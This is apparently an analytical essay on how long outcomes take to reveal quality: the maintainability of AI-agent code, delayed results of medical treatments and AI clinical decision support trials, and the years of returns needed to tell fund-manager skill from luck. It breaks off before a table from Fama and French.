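The correlation can also change once people know that a rating matters. WUTC (2014), an American public radio station, reported Pellizzari's claim that course evaluations may motivate the opposite of good teaching. If a university starts promoting teachers by exam results, or by ratings that track them, ambitious teachers will shift their effort towards the exam and others will not. That increases D and lowers the correlation, so a rating that was a fair guide can become a bad one once promotions depend on it.

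## How soon does the maintainability of software show?

A programmer who makes today's tests pass but leaves the code awkward to change has taken on technical debt. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard definition of technical debt as design choices that are convenient in the short term but make later changes harder or even impossible. Technical debt lowers the maintainability of software, meaning how easily people can later understand, correct and extend it.

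The interest on technical debt is the extra work in each later change. Suppose a shortcut saves ten hours today and adds two hours to every change that follows. Five changes use up the saving. If someone changes the code every two months, the shortcut looks like good work for ten months, and it really is good work if nobody ever changes the code. How soon maintainability shows therefore depends on how often people change the code as well as on how bad the code is.

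### Why tests miss it

Tests compare a program's results with the right ones, so they can't detect code that gives the right results but is hard to change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Needle in the Repo*, where an AI model has to extend a C++ function called "add" to more types of number over three steps. Of the 23 AI configurations they tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. This version passes all the tests because every copy adds correctly, but anyone who needs another type later has to write another copy, whereas a single general definition would have handled it without any change.

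The benchmark contains 21 cases, each with hidden tests of what the code does and a hidden check of its structure. The configurations passed both in 36.2 per cent of attempts on average, and the best one did so in 57.1 per cent. In 64 of the 483 attempts (about 13 per cent), the code passed every test and failed only the structural check. These made up about 27 per cent of the attempts that passed the tests.

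The structural check happens immediately, so it relies on a forecast of the changes people will ask for. If nobody needs another type of number, the extra copies of "add" do almost no harm. Zhu and colleagues built each case around one weakness and present the benchmark as a way to diagnose such weaknesses rather than as a sample of ordinary programming.

Human reviewers can catch some of what tests miss. METR's publication list, *Research*, summarises an August 2025 comparison of automatic scoring with a fuller assessment of the same kind of work. AI systems often wrote code that scored well but wasn't ready for use because of problems with test coverage, formatting and code quality. METR thinks this helps explain why AI tools raise productivity less than their benchmark results suggest. A reviewer can see missing tests and untidy formatting at once, but still has to guess which changes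 people will want later.

### Assigning the next task at once

Patel and colleagues, whose experiment produced the two versions of the Go heartbeat function, used an actual change instead of the guess. Their method, CodeThread, uses tasks from four existing benchmarks. Each task consists of a project's code, a request to fix or add something, and tests that check whether the result works.

They emptied the relevant functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the project's existing behaviour and still failed those for the new request. This gave them two versions of the project with the same test results, one with the human's functions and one with the agent's. They then gave the same model the original request for each version and used the original tests to check whether it had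 succeeded.

The method was suitable for 1,377 tasks. Patel and colleagues tried four models, and their main comparison uses only the tasks for which all four produced a usable first version. Adding up their results gives 406 such tasks and the following totals.

| Model | Solved when building on human code | Solved when building on agent code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
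| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |

The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer changes to professional software. Drops averaged 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 4.1 points for fixing bugs.

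Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, equally well in one and better in three. Some of these results rest on very few tasks. The comparison included only 16 tasks from FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there means it solved one more task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points means it solved two fewer.

GPT-5's other two gains were on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark. Patel and colleagues suggest that these gains may reflect its lower starting point rather than robustness. But GPT-5 solved 187 tasks on human code, so its score could have fallen a long way. It may write code that it can build on about as easily as human code.

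Each model made only one attempt per version, and agents' results vary from run to run, so some differences would have appeared even between identical copies. But those differences would have favoured each version about equally often. In the wider set of tasks, the two versions led to different results 454 times, and the human version led to success in 64 per cent of those cases.

Some of the human code's advantage may come from factors other than maintainability. The projects are public, so the models' training data may have included the original functions. The tests for the follow-on request come from the original project and may depend on details of the human code that the agent had no access to.

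### What the usual code metrics missed

Developers often estimate maintainability with static metrics, which are calculated from the text of the code. Patel and colleagues used four: the number of separate paths through a function, how deeply its conditions are nested, how many operations it contains and how many lines it has. For the cases where only one version led to success, they tested whether differences in these metrics predicted which one.

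The four metrics did not predict whether the human version would win when they were measured on the first-step code. A typical difference in any of them multiplied the odds that the human version would win by between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relation. These estimates are imprecise (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of paths runs from 0.53 to 1.61), so a moderate effect is still possible.

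How the code handled bad input was a better clue. If a setting is missing, for example, a human's function might stop with an error while an agent's carries on with an empty value. Where the agent had changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model identified the changes, and a human check of 50 of its labels confirmed 48.

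The odds also rose when the agent added more lines to its own code than to the human's during the follow-on task. But nobody can measure this until the follow-on task is over, so it can't serve as a warning when the code is delivered.

Even the better clue accounts for only a minority of the failures. In 262 cases, the agent had changed the code's behaviour or approach and only the human version led to success. The language model traced the failure to the change in 54 of these cases and judged it unrelated in 195. Patel and colleagues don't know what caused those 195 failures.

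A function that treats missing settings differently is a different kind of problem from a badly organised one, because more thorough tests could have caught it on the first day. Part of the gap that Patel and colleagues measured may therefore reflect incomplete original tests rather than debt that only a later change could expose.

Newer models have overtaken all four models in the study, and two steps are too few to show whether small problems build up. No human did the follow-on work, so the results don't show whether people have the same trouble.

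### When people take over the code

Borg and colleagues tested this with 151 developers, 95 per cent of them professionals, and registered their plan before collecting data. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

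Developers took a median of 136 minutes on the second task when the code was AI-assisted and 173 minutes when it was not, but individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, which is consistent with AI assistance cutting the next developer's time by about half or adding about a fifth to it.

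Other measures also showed little difference. Tests covered about 70 per cent of the code in both groups. CodeHealth scores run from 1 to 10 and fall with each known structural problem. The average was 8.49 for extensions of AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, but the completion times don't depend on that score.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers in the second phase but had 75. That gave them a 57 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation and a 17 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth. CodeThread's average drop of about 5.5 points is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the experiment would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size on human developers.

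Many developers also took breaks and had to estimate how long they had worked, which added noise. Several found the second task very easy, and one needed fewer than ten lines of code. An easy task is a weak test of maintainability because it is usually easy to do even in awkward code.

In late 2024, when Borg and colleagues ran their experiment, most participants used AI tools that suggested code or answered questions. A developer had therefore usually chosen what to keep, whereas CodeThread's agents wrote their functions alone. Both results could be right if a competent developer removes most of the problems before passing the code on.

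### Code that nobody changes

Records from real projects avoid artificial tasks but are harder to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by coding agents with 508 created by humans in the same 100 popular repositories. It followed each file for at least six months. Developers and agents made 1,543 later changes to the agents' files and 1,695 to the humans'.

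The gap was largest in the first month, when agents' files received about half as many changes as humans' files, and it narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12 per cent of the changes to agents' files and 17 per cent of those to humans' files, while new features made up 22 per cent for agents' files and 15 per cent for humans'. Humans made 83 per cent of the changes to agents' files.

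Sawada and colleagues conclude that agent-written code doesn't impose a significant maintenance burden. But they acknowledge that the low number of changes could have other explanations, which have very different implications.

The code may be stable because it worked from the beginning, because nobody uses it and so nobody has discovered its faults, or because developers find it so hard to understand that they avoid touching it. In the last case, debt would reduce the number of changes and could make the worst files look like the best.

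Change counts can't distinguish these explanations, but other records could help. Stable code runs often and produces few fault reports, while logs would show that unused code never runs. If developers are avoiding a file, the few changes to it should take unusually long, and new code nearby should repeat or work around what the file already does.

Developers may also have given agents simpler or less central work, which would need fewer changes whoever wrote it. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by the account that submitted the file, so some of the "human" files may contain code that a developer got from an AI assistant. If so, the true difference between agent and human code could be larger than they measured.

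### Debt across a whole project

A project can become harder to maintain even if each new file is fairly tidy, because developers have more code to understand. In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study, one participant submitted 10,788 new lines with AI help, while nobody working without it added more than 660. About 90 per cent of that submission consisted of comments, tests and a large software library, and its CodeHealth score was the second highest in the phase. The score is an average over files, so adding files doesn't in itself lower it.

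He and colleagues studied this in whole projects after developers adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to Borg and colleagues, the study examined 806 GitHub projects, comparing changes in adopters with changes in other projects over the same period. Adopters produced code much faster at first, but they also accumulated more complex code and more warnings from programs that scan code for likely problems. Sawada and colleagues give the long-term increases as 41 per cent for complexity and 30 per cent for warnings, and report that the growing technical debt slowed later development.

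This result may be compatible with CodeThread, where complexity predicted nothing, because Patel and colleagues compared versions of the same few functions, which rarely differ much in complexity. A metric too crude to separate two similar functions may still be useful when a whole project becomes 41 per cent more complex. The later slowdown matters more than the warnings because it actually held developers back.

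Multi-step benchmarks try to reproduce this accumulation in less time. Patel and colleagues describe SWE-CI as tracking how many tests pass as an agent keeps editing the same code, and SlopCodeBench as tracking how behaviour drifts over repeated changes. They point out that following one sequence of changes doesn't separate the effect of inheriting an agent's code from the difficulty of making many changes in a row. CodeThread separates the two by also making the same request on human-written code, but for only one further step.

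In *Needle in the Repo*, by Zhu and colleagues, AI configurations solved 53.5 per cent of the single-change cases but only 20.6 per cent of those where each step built on the last. Early mistakes could explain the difference, because a model that copies the code for "add" for one type of number tends to keep copying it. But the multi-step cases also covered harder problems, such as keeping the parts of a program independent of one another, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of early mistakes.

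*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a study and has no results yet. The researchers intend to return established projects to their state before old bug fixes and other changes, have agents redo the work, and compare how technical debt grows over successive releases in the agents' versions and the human ones. They will use only changes made before 2021, to keep AI-written code out of the human versions. This could compress years of development into a much shorter experiment. But they will measure debt with static metrics, so they will still have to show that a worse score makes later work slower or more likely to fail.

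### How much of the wait a follow-on task removes

The files in Sawada and colleagues' study received about three changes each over six months or more, so an observer would have waited two months or longer, on average, between chances to see how well a file took a change. The developers in Borg and colleagues' study typically made their changes in under three hours. By assigning a follow-on task, experimenters can therefore replace months of waiting with an afternoon's work, provided that the change they choose resembles what users will really ask for.

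CodeThread had the advantage of using requests from each project's actual history, which code written today doesn't have. The owner of new code can invent ten plausible requests and see how hard they are to implement. This gives an early proxy for maintainability, but its value depends on how well the invented requests match the ones that eventually arrive.

Small increases in effort are the hardest to detect in a two-step experiment. If each change made the next one take 1 per cent more work, the second would take only 1 per cent more than the first, but the hundredth would take about 2.7 times as much. Since Borg and colleagues needed 128 developers to detect a difference of half a standard deviation reliably, they would have needed about 12,800 to detect one a tenth as large. The growth is much easier to see over a long sequence of changes. Developers might stop it by tidying the code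 as they go, but they have little reason to do so in an experiment with only two steps.

Years of use also bring events that are hard to simulate. The people who remember why the code works leave the company, the program's dependencies change or disappear, and users want things nobody foresaw. Only a long record can show how often these events happen to a given kind of code and how much they cost.

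But the people or agents doing the maintenance will also change over those years. A future agent might easily rewrite code that today's agents can't handle, in which case current follow-on tasks overstate how hard the code will be to maintain. It might also have to maintain far more code than any team could have written by hand. A company choosing a coding agent this year can't wait for a ten-year record, because by then the agent that wrote the code will probably have been out of use for most of the decade.

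## How long does medical advice take to prove right or wrong?

The outcome of medical advice can take from days to decades to appear, and a clinic may make decisions across that range in one morning.

| Decision | Early sign | Delayed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a broken wrist | An X-ray the same day shows whether the bones line up | The wrist works again within weeks or months |
| Antibiotic for a bladder infection | The pain eases within days | The infection stays away over the next few weeks |
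| Blood-pressure tablets | Blood pressure falls within weeks | Fewer strokes over several years |
| Cancer screening | A scan finds a small tumour | Fewer deaths, often ten years later or more |
| Vaccinating a twelve-year-old against the virus behind most cervical cancer | Antibodies appear within weeks | Fewer cancers decades later |

In the wrist case, the early sign is nearly the same as the outcome, but in the tablet, scan and vaccine cases it is only a proxy for the outcome.

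Even a short wait may not give a clear answer, since most sore throats clear up within about a week with or without antibiotics.

Screening can also make survival look longer when treatment achieves nothing. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. He survives for three years if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, but for seven if a scan finds the same tumour at 63. A hospital that measures five-year survival would count only the second case as a success, although he dies at 70 in both. Researchers avoid this mistake by comparing death rates between people who were offered screening and people who were not.

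### Drugs that calmed the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists hoped that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them well, and doctors could see the improvement on a heart recording.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes safety data from the early 1980s that linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with existing heart disease. In 1982 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of four drugs in 500 patients. According to Veeva, a trial registry, the pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected death rates.

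The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly and, according to 2 Minute Medicine, looked for those whose extra beats fell by 80 to 90 per cent. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to one of the two drugs or to a placebo. The drugs had therefore already worked, by the early measure, in every patient they assigned.

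After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows. The totals are those that NEJM Journal Watch gives for the final analysis.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate and killed about one extra patient for every 21 who took them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports one-year survival of 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo.

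The investigators stopped both drugs in 1989 after an interim analysis. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, by Pratt and Moye, gives the preliminary finding as a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from disturbed rhythm. The final counts still show unmistakable harm, but they imply a smaller increase of about 2.6-fold. Trials stopped early because of a large difference tend to overstate it, since they are more likely to be stopped when chance has exaggerated the effect.

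Extra heartbeats were a misleading sign because they indicated danger without necessarily causing it. Suppressing them did not repair the damaged heart, and the drugs also did harm that counting extra beats could not detect. Rhythm disturbances were about as common in both groups but killed more often in patients on the drugs, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs made them more deadly. Fainting, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were also about equally common, so doctors could not have detected the danger from the survivors' health either.

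A doctor could not have learned from ordinary practice that the drugs increased deaths. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months if they took the drugs and 0.7 if they did not. About half of doctors with 20 patients on the drugs would see one death or none, and a death soon after a heart attack would not have surprised them. Meanwhile, the treatment would have looked successful on every heart recording.

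CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine, and the investigators stopped that part early too because more patients were dying on it. The result applies most directly to people like those in the trial, who had all had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it too readily to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

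### A benefit that took twenty years

CAST produced an answer quickly because its patients were at high risk and the drugs did great harm. Benefits can take much longer to appear. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study randomly assigned people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes to either intensive blood sugar control with insulin or tablets, or conventional treatment, which began with diet.

When the trial ended in 1997, after about ten years for a typical patient, intensive blood sugar control had reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes. But the reduction in heart attacks fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no clear difference in deaths. Within a year, the two groups' blood sugar had become similar. The investigators kept following them, and ten years later the patients who had started on intensive control showed significantly fewer heart attacks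 and deaths, a pattern doctors call the "legacy effect".

A reviewer who concluded in 1997 that intensive blood sugar control saved no lives would have been wrong, despite having ten years of randomised evidence. Measuring blood sugar again in 1998 wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because by then the groups had similar levels.

### Satisfied patients

Some American health plans use patients' satisfaction ratings to help set doctors' pay. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) examined whether satisfied patients did better afterwards. They used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents rated their doctors on listening, explaining things, showing respect and taking enough time, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10.

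Fenton and colleagues compared each person's answers with their use of health care in the following year. For 36,428 people, they also had national death records covering 3.9 years on average. They adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of care and other differences. The results below compare the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter.

| Outcome | Most satisfied compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
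|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

One possible reason is that patients often ask for tests and drugs they don't need. Doctors who agree have happier patients, but every unnecessary treatment carries some risk.

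Alternatively, very ill people may depend more on their doctors, grow closer to them and rate them more highly. They would then be both more satisfied and more likely to die, whatever the doctors did. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding people who rated their health as poor and those with three or more chronic diseases. The difference in the risk of death grew from 26 to 44 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 88 per cent). The most satisfied patients also reported better health on average than the least satisfied.

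This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about how ill someone is. After adjustment for other differences, people in poor health were also more likely than those in excellent health to be among the most satisfied. The risk of death also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. In the second and third quarters, it was only 8 and 2 per cent higher than in the least satisfied quarter, which could easily be chance. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, suggested several methodological reasons for the pattern and asked whether the result was spurious.

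The study is weak evidence that pleasing patients shortens their lives, because nobody assigned these patients to doctors at random, the way the Air Force Academy assigned students to professors. It does give hospitals good reason not to assume that their best-rated doctors are the best at keeping patients alive.

### Grading the advice

Most tests of AI medical advice evaluate only the advice. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, scores a model's answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. This scoring can catch an answer that leaves out an obvious warning sign, but nobody follows the advice, so there are no patient outcomes to measure.

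*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied an AI tool in use at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its officers, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

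A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, they found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The physicians saw only what the officers had written, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than in the care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grade the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when physicians graded them. They suggest this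 may be because a language model had also helped to shape the notes.

Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit to ask how they felt. Among those who answered, 3.8 per cent of the AI group were no better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). About 60 per cent of patients had no recorded answer.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Where the physicians judged that an officer had prescribed inappropriate medicine, 7.9 per cent of patients sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent where they judged all the medicine appropriate. Korom and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. But they think patients were judging whether they had received the medicine they wanted.

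### Following the patients for two weeks

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same tool's effect on patients, a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, seen by 103 officers who worked either with the tool or without it.

Callers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Physicians, also unaware of the group, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

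Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The mix of clinics may explain the reversal, since one clinic treated 23 per cent of the AI group and only 9 per cent of the other.

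As in the earlier study, physicians preferred the AI group's notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. Patients' satisfaction was the same in both groups. The two immediate evaluations therefore differed, and two weeks of follow-up could not show which was the better indicator of patients' health.

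Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2 to 1 per cent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. At this trial's pace, enrolling that many would take more than three years, even though each patient's outcome is known in two weeks. By then the clinics would probably be using a different model. GPT-4o is already well behind current models, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a lasting estimate.

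### Harms beyond the last phone call

Two weeks is long enough to detect a sharp rise in missed pneumonia, wrong doses or other mistakes that soon send people back to a clinic. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital, so the results could rule out a very large increase in such events but not a moderate one. The trial would probably have missed rare harms. If the tool caused a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, there would be a 63 per cent chance that nobody in the AI group had one.

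Slower harms would not have appeared within two weeks, however many patients took part. If the tool distracted an officer from high blood pressure, the stroke might come ten years later. Agweyu and colleagues could only count how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or started treatment. They found no clear difference, but the odds of starting treatment could have been anywhere from 63 per cent lower to 23 per cent higher with the tool. A visit that missed a slow-growing cancer would also look successful after two weeks. Unnecessary antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria that harm other people, who would not receive follow-up calls.

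The same limit hides benefits. WEMU reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi examined a four-month-old boy for what she thought was a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, someone calling two weeks later might have heard that the cold was gone and recorded a success.

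Physicians can look for some of these slow harms by reading the advice instead of waiting for its results. In the trial, they judged 42 of 1,000 serious alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of the system, and found actively harmful advice in 7.8 per cent (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). Yet Penda's own staff had audited 100 visits with that version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8 per cent of such visits contained advice the staff would recognise as harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of cases.

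Researchers could also follow patients for longer by linking clinic records to later hospital and death records, much as Fenton and colleagues linked survey answers to deaths. This is cheaper than phoning thousands of people for ten years. But the trial enrolled patients for a single visit, whereas the diabetes patients had years of different treatment. One visit with the tool would make little difference to most people's health a decade later, so to measure long-term effects, researchers would need to keep some officers working without it for years.

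## How many years of returns separate skill from luck?

It can take longer than a career to tell an investor's skill from luck, because luck affects one year's return far more than skill does. Nearly all of this delay comes from collecting enough evidence. The results themselves seem to arrive much faster than those of a cancer screening, since an investor can look up a fund's value every day.

Alpha is the amount by which an investment's return exceeds that of a benchmark with similar risk. The benchmark is often an index fund, which cheaply holds a whole market instead of picking shares. If a manager earns 9 per cent in a year when a comparable index fund earns 7 per cent, her alpha for the year is 2 percentage points.

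### The required record

Suppose a manager's alpha averages α a year and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ. Over n years, good and bad luck partly cancel out, so her average alpha has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Dividing the average by this gives the t-statistic:

t = α√n / σ

A manager without skill gets a t-statistic above 2 only about 2.3 per cent of the time, so 2 is a common threshold. Calling the threshold z and solving for the number of years gives

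n = (zσ/α)²

IFA's *Paradox of Skill* (2022) assumes an alpha of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 6 per cent, which IFA considers representative of US share funds. At those values, a manager needs 36 years of returns to reach a z of 2. With an alpha of 1 per cent and the same standard deviation, she would need 144 years. IFA sells index portfolios, so it gains when investors give up on finding good managers, but the 36-year figure follows from the formula.

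Even 36 years gives her only an even chance of passing, because her average over that time is as likely to fall below 2 per cent as above it. For an 80 per cent chance, the required record is

n = ((z + 0.84)σ/α)²

This comes to about 73 years, or 71 with the lower threshold of 1.96 that statisticians often use. The table shows how the same manager, with a constant true alpha of 2 per cent, would fare over different periods.

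| Length of record | Chance that her t-statistic exceeds 2 | Chance that she is behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 23% |
| 10 years | 17% | 15% |
| 20 years | 31% | 7% |
| 36 years | 50% | 2% |
| 73 years | 80% | 0.2% |

After ten years, this good manager is almost as likely to have trailed the benchmark as to have proved her skill. Successful real funds also have long bad spells. CFA Institute's *Skill Ratio* (2018) cites research by the consultants Dimeo, Schneider & Associates on funds that finished a ten-year period in the top quarter of their peer group. Of these, 56 per cent had spent at least one five-year spell in the bottom half, and 92 per cent at least one three-year spell, so an investor who sold every fund after three poor years would have sold most of the eventual winners.

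### Why published figures differ

The economist Kenneth French said on a podcast that it would take 64 years for a manager with an alpha of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, according to Price Action Lab's *Track Record Length For Determining Fund Manager Skill*. This manager has a much higher alpha than IFA's but needs a longer record, because 20 per cent is roughly the volatility of the stock market.

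Price Action Lab compares the fund's average return of 15 per cent with a market return fixed at 10 per cent. But most share funds rise and fall with the market, and subtracting the market's actual return each year removes much of that movement. If the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 6 per cent, it takes less than six years to distinguish an alpha of 5 per cent from luck. The 64-year figure applies to a manager whose returns are largely unrelated to the benchmark's, or to an investor who doesn't use the benchmark properly.

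IFA also has a table that doubles every figure, so its 2 per cent manager needs 72 years. (One entry is mistakenly 16 years instead of 18, which is twice nine.) IFA doubles the figures to guard against a lucky run, by requiring a t-statistic of 2 in each of two separate periods. The result is almost the same as the 71 to 73 years above, but it is the answer to a different question. Compared with a single test on the whole 72 years, splitting them into two tests reduces an unskilled manager's chance of passing to about 1 in 1,900, but it also reduces the skilled manager's chance from 80 per cent to 25 per cent.

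Somerset Webb, in *Fund manager performance*, reports an even longer wait of up to 175 years, from a paper by Ramasastry Ambarish and Lester Seigel. The formula above gives 175 years if we assume an alpha of about 0.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 6 per cent, which is not unusually pessimistic.

The length of record needed depends only on the ratio α/σ, which fund managers call the information ratio. In Firstlinks' *Making sense of performance statistics*, the investment officer David Bell suggests that a ratio of 0.5 over more than ten years deserves respect. A manager with that ratio reaches a t-statistic of 2 after 16 years.

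### More prices or more bets

Replacing a fund's 36 yearly returns with 9,000 daily ones does not make the estimate of its average return more precise, as Merton (1980) shows in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*. If a fund grows from $100 to $200 in ten years, its average growth rate is about 7 per cent a year with continuous compounding, however often anyone checks the price, because the daily movements cancel out of the average. In Merton's model, the variance of the estimated average is σ²/h, where h is the length of the record in years, so it does not depend on the number of observations.

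Long records of whole markets have the same problem. Merton gives the standard deviation of US market returns as 20.4 per cent a year between 1926 and 1978. With 52 years of data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average yearly return would still extend about 5.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

Daily prices do help to measure risk. Merton calculates that the error in an estimate of the market's variance is about 19 times as large with yearly data as with daily data. An investor can therefore discover within months that a supposedly cautious manager is taking large risks, long before learning whether those risks bring higher returns.

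More decisions, unlike more prices, can shorten the wait. Suppose r is the correlation between a manager's forecasts for shares and how those shares then perform against the benchmark. If she makes N independent bets of equal size a year, her information ratio is approximately r√N, a relationship that investors call Grinold's law or the fundamental law of active management. The required record is then

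n = z² / (r²N)

With r at 0.05, her forecasts are only slightly better than chance, and she needs 1,600 bets to reach a t-statistic of 2. That number comes from 4/r², the same rule that applies to ratings of factory designs. She would need about 36 years at 44 bets a year, 4 years at 400 bets a year, or 400 years at 4 bets a year.

The bets have to be independent. A manager who buys 40 banks because she expects interest rates to rise has made something much closer to one bet than to 40. An adviser who moves clients between shares and bonds once a year may not make enough decisions in an entire career for anyone to judge them by their results.

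### Losses that have not happened yet

The calculations so far assume that yearly alphas roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that a fund sells other investors insurance against a crash. It beats its benchmark by 2 per cent in 19 years out of 20 and trails it by 38 per cent in the year of the crash, so its true alpha is zero. There is a 60 per cent chance that the first ten years pass without a crash. If they do, the fund will have beaten the benchmark by exactly 2 per cent every year, and its t-statistic will be infinite.

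David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's "minimum track record length" adjusts for lopsided returns. For a test of whether alpha is above zero, the number of periods required is

1 + (1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) × (z/S)²

Here S is average alpha divided by its standard deviation for one period, such as a month. γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative when extreme losses are larger or more common than extreme gains. γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common.

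For IFA's manager, S is about 0.096 a month. If her monthly alphas had a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, she would need a record of about 44 years instead of 36. But the adjustment depends on losses already in the record, so it cannot identify the crash insurer before the first crash, and an investor would have to look at what the fund holds.

### Skill among thousands of managers

Investors rarely evaluate a manager chosen at random. If 5,000 managers had no skill, about 114 would still have a t-statistic above 2 by luck, and those managers would be the ones advertising their records.

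In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Fama and French estimated what luck alone would produce. They took the monthly returns of 3,156 actively managed US share funds between 1984 and 2006 and subtracted each fund's estimated alpha, which left returns that varied realistically but reflected no skill. They then built 10,000 artificial histories by drawing months at random, using the same months for every fund so that funds still rose and fell together. The table compares the t-statistics from these histories with the funds' actual t-statistics.

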